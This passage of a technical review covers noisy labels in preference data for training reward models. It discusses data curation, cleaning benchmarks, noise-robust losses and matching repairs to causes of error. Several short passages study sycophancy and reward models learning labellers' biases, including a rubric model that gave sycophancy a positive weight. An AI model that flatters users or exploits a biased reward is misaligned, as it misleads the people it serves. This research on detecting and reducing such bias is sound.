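1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it is and what a good answer needs.
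2. Human annotators label some of the pairs. They can use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants, but they make the final decision.
3. The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the human-labelled ones.
4. For each pair that the reward model gets wrong, the team finds up to eight similar unverified pairs. It finds fewer for pairs that the model gets right with low confidence.
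5. Several language models label the new pairs by vote, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage needed no further human work. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified labels, then kept pairs whose original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges.

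Liu and colleagues tested the method on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. These are average benchmark scores during the first stage:

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone, rejected pairs flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
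| Filtered with human guidance, rejected pairs flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The curve for unfiltered data was nearly flat, and adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage didn't improve on the starting model. So the main problem wasn't a shortage of similar data. It wasn't capacity either, because scores kept rising with curated data. The filter changed the mixture of pairs as well as their labels, so it doesn't isolate label error. The flipping test is more informative because it restored the pairs the filter had removed, with their labels reversed, and the score rose by another four points.

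In a separate test, a model trained on all the popular open preference datasets the researchers had collected averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

They also compared three ways of using human annotators in the first round, and a second look at the pairs helped little until annotators had the means to check the answers. The starting model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the AI-written descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search and other tools. Each method used a different subset of pairs, and earlier models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4 gain could therefore be chance, but the 3.2 gain is hard to explain that way.

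The new Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, 16.7 points higher than the older Skywork model with the same base, which averaged 69.1. Using a larger model produced a smaller gain. Among the new Qwen3 models, going from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the average by 8.4 points, from 70.9 to 79.3.

The first comparison changes both the quality and the quantity of the data. The older data had about 80,000 pairs and the new data has 26 million. To separate the two effects, the team would have to train on 80,000 curated pairs and on 26 million uncurated ones. Some of its results approximate this test. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, while millions of extra uncurated pairs barely helped. More data seems to have been useful only after the labels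 improved.

Land and Bikel's suspicion that the training data overlaps with the benchmarks also applies to these averages. Liu and colleagues removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a later search for runs as short as five words found no genuine overlap, but such searches can miss reworded questions. Policies trained against the reward models provide better evidence. A Llama policy's average on four chat benchmarks fell from 33.2 to 31.6 when trained against an older eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, but rose to 40.9 when trained against the new one. An older 27-billion-parameter reward model raised the average only to 34.4, while a new four-billion-parameter model raised it to 38.2.

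The human labeling was slow but not especially expensive. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The researchers also suggest spending $50,000 on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each and several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each. The human and AI labels alone would use up that budget, so a team would need to buy fewer of them to afford the filtered pairs.

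### Removing suspect pairs or flipping their labels

Most teams can't repeat a nine-month project, but they can run an automatic cleaning method. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 such methods on four preference datasets. Some methods use an AI judge or reward models to find suspect labels. Others select pairs by other signs of quality, such as prompt complexity. For five ways of finding suspect pairs, the benchmark tests both removing the pairs and flipping their labels.

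Yeh and Li trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on each cleaned dataset with DPO, then had a separate reward model score its responses. The most successful method used a committee of six public reward models and removed a pair if most of them disagreed with its label. It had the highest average score on all four datasets:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, pairs removed | Majority vote, labels flipped |
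|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Across all five ways of finding suspect pairs, removing the pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Flipping gave a lower score than no cleaning in 17 of the 20, and removal did so in seven.

Yeh and Li examined 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts. Some users only said hello or asked for product descriptions without providing any information about the products. In other datasets, both responses could be harmful. Flipping the labels can't fix such pairs, but removing the pairs can help. Some flagged labels were correct, so flipping them introduced new errors.

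Why, then, did flipping help Skywork-Reward-V2? The likely answer is the accuracy of the filter. When people checked pairs that the Skywork filter had flipped, they agreed with the new label 92% of the time. For a filter that combined two older reward models, they agreed only 60% of the time. Suppose that each filter keeps 80 of every 100 pairs and flips the other 20, and that the remaining label errors are random. By the earlier rule that n labels with a share f wrong are worth n(1 − 2f)² correct ones, the filters compare as follows:

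| Filter | Kept labels that are right | Flipped labels that are right | Value of the kept pairs | Value with the flipped pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Skywork's two reward models | 86% | 92% | 41.5 | 55.4 |

With the older filter, the flipped pairs add nothing even in this favourable case. If the errors also follow a pattern, flipping can do harm. In the Skywork results without human guidance, flipping lowered the score at seven of the nine points measured, which fits this account. A team should therefore have people check a sample of the proposed flips, and remove the pairs if the new labels aren't clearly more reliable.

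PrefCleanBench has limits as a test of reward models. It mainly tests policies trained directly on preferences, and other models score the results. The scoring model may also favour the same kinds of responses as the committee. Yeh and Li chose the committee from the RewardBench leaderboard, where Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models had the same base model or very similar training data. The four datasets have no reference judgements, so the benchmark can't show how many of the flagged labels were wrong.

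An improvement after cleaning doesn't prove that labels were the problem. One method ignores the preference labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most complex requests, yet it still beat the uncleaned data on three of the four datasets.

The benchmark also includes a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy, which allows a rough crossed experiment. Each cell below gives the gain in average score, and "cleaning" refers to majority-vote removal.

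| Dataset | Gain from the larger policy, without and with cleaning | Gain from cleaning, smaller and larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 1.56 and 1.43 | 1.42 and 1.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.08 and 1.17 | 0.05 and 0.14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.60 and 1.05 | 2.71 and 2.16 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2.50 and 2.94 | −0.12 and 0.33 |

Cleaning the data helped more than using a larger policy on PKU-SafeRLHF, about as much on Anthropic-HH, and hardly at all on the other two datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the larger policy's gains reflect better writing as well as better judgement, and because cleaning reduced the number of pairs. Still, the datasets differ enough that a team shouldn't assume another team's diagnosis applies to its own data.

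### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A team can also leave the labels alone and change how the model learns from them. Let ε be the probability that a label has been flipped, m the margin in favour of the recorded choice, and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) the usual loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss used in robust DPO, which also works for reward models:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

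The second term subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the better response a margin of 2. The usual loss on a correct label is 0.13. The corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is right and 2.79 if it is wrong. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the usual loss with correct labels.

The correction is undefined at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. The corrected loss on a single pair also has no lower limit, because ℓ(−m) grows with m. A model that can memorise individual pairs can therefore keep lowering its loss by making its margins more extreme.

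The more serious assumption is that ε is the same for every pair. In the earlier example of labellers who prefer longer responses, 20% of all labels are wrong, but two thirds are wrong on pairs where the shorter response is better. Setting ε = 0.2 in the correction makes the model more confident in the wrong response on those pairs. The apparent preference for the longer response rises from 67% to (0.667 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 78%, and the best margin rises from 0.69 to 1.25.

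Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid having to know ε. They use losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant, K. With random flips, the expected loss is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

For any ε below one half, the same model minimises both this loss and the loss on correct labels. Its scores preserve the order of the responses but not necessarily the margins between them. The researchers prove that a correct ranking is enough for the optimised policy to improve on its starting point, although that doesn't make it the best possible policy.

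Their method also covers annotators who make more mistakes in one direction, such as favouring whichever response appears first. They also give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model. This annotator would mislabel every pair that the older model should have won, so the error rate for those pairs would be 100%, but the proof requires rates below 50%.

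*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the flip probability depend on the content of the pair. This is more realistic, but the probability is harder to estimate without some trusted labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to train a network that predicts which of a weaker model's labels are reliable, then trains a stronger model on those. The trusted labels have to include the kinds of pairs the weaker model mislabels.

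Evidence for simple corrections is mixed. In Yeh and Li's experiments on uncleaned data, policies trained with robust DPO scored lower than those trained with ordinary DPO on all four datasets. The settings may have favored one method, but robust DPO isn't a safe default.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose SelectiveRM, which ignores the labels that fit worst with the model's predictions for similar texts. When they flipped 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, R² (the share of the variation in the correct labels that a model explained) was 0.642 with ordinary training, 0.668 with a standard loss correction and 0.772 with SelectiveRM.

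They also varied the size of the base model:

| Training method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.735 | 0.775 |

Here the gains from the two repairs add up. Increasing model size adds about 0.04 and improving the training method adds about 0.09, in either order, so the smaller model with the better method beats the larger one without it. The researchers kept the base models fixed and trained only a small network on top, which may be why the larger model gained little more than the smaller one from cleaner training. The label flips were also artificial. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail if the errors look like a consistent pattern, as they would if labellers shared a bias.

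SelectiveRM needs an estimate of how many labels to ignore, and that estimate can be badly wrong. A standard tool flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as suspect. It examined 321,600 examples, twice the number of training pairs, so each response apparently had its own label of good or bad. But the rejected response to one prompt can be better than the chosen response to another, so many of the flagged labels may be correct as comparisons. If so, a team that discarded the flagged 39% would be responding to a problem it had created by splitting the comparisons into separate labels.

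### Matching the repair to the cause

| Repair | Cause it suits | Main assumption | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or better pretrained model | Capacity error | The labels point the right way | Every score costs more, and the model may copy a shared bias more closely |
| More reasoning or tools | Capacity error on answers the model could work out or look up | The model applies the right standard | Slower scoring and more elaborate reasons for the same mistake |
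| More pairs from the same source | Estimation error or random label error | Labelling mistakes cancel out | The team pays for the same mistakes again |
| Expert or AI-assisted labels | Systematic label error | The new labellers don't share the old bias | Little improvement if the model can't learn the distinctions |
| Clearer instructions | Confusion about what counts as better | The new rule describes what developers want | Annotators agree more, but on the wrong standard |
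| Noise-corrected loss | Random label error | Flips don't depend on the content of the pair | A systematic bias can become stronger |
| Model of disagreement | Real differences in taste | There are enough labels to tell taste from error | The model treats mistakes as legitimate preferences |

A larger model can increase error when labellers are impressed by a subtle but invalid argument, as in the earlier case. Suppose that one response contains such an argument in 10% of pairs, and labellers choose that response 70% of the time. A small model guesses on these pairs, which adds 5 percentage points to its error rate. A large model learns to favour the invalid argument every time, which adds 10. The large model still scores better against the labels, because it matches the labellers' choices on 70% of these pairs instead of 50%.

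Sycophancy may be a real example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work in which sycophantic behaviour tended to increase with model size. Those results come from assistants, whose sycophancy can have other sources, so they don't show that larger reward models learn the bias better. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labellers are most biased towards agreement when they label responses to their own prompts. If so, having someone else label the responses would be a simple repair.

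Sometimes the right response to biased labels is to give the reward model less capacity. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that bases its scores on a rubric of rated behaviours, such as sycophancy, so it has little opportunity to learn biases that the rubric doesn't describe. When the researchers fitted the model to an AI judge's preferences, it gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the judge's written guidelines discouraged it. They then fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours couldn't have positive weights, which protects against known biases. But limiting the model to the rubric also stops it from learning good qualities that the rubric leaves out.

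For questions a model could work out, more reasoning may be more cost-effective than more parameters. But on JudgeBench, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, shared o3-mini's weakness on facts, judging 92.9% of coding pairs correctly but only 59.1% of knowledge pairs. A team whose errors are mostly about facts should therefore try a search tool or a better pretrained model before adding longer reasoning.

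Collecting more pairs is the simplest remedy for random errors, and preference pretraining such as WorldPM can replace some of those pairs when human labels are scarce. AI can also label the extra pairs cheaply. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge's labels matched human ones on 68% of pairs from Chatbot Arena. If the mismatches were random errors by the judge, each AI label would be worth (1 − 2 × 0.32)², or 13%, of a human label. AI labels would then be more cost-effective if they cost less than about an eighth as much as human labels.

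Experts should be able to correct systematic errors, and influence scores can suggest which labels to check first. But a repair that targets only the bias can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier experiments with two methods of reducing length bias, one of which balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the training data. Both methods weakened the link between length and score, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted a longer response.

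Removing every wrong label can also weaken the training data. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained strong models on mathematics answers from weaker ones, and the strong models overfitted to the wrong answers. Filtering those answers out, when done alone, lowered the quality of the remaining questions, which can leave the strong models worse at hard problems. A weaker model's mistakes are likely to be concentrated on hard questions, so a team that deletes them can replace label errors with a coverage gap. Correcting the labels avoids this but takes more work.

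When annotators give conflicting labels, clearer instructions and modeling the disagreement can both help. In experiments they regard as preliminary, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features, such as text formatting. They also found that writing down what each pair was supposed to test improved the AI labels and helped avoid such conflicts. A written standard makes sense if the developer wants one answer for everyone. If users really want different things, enforcing a single standard would make the labels more consistent but leave some users with a reward model that is wrong for them.
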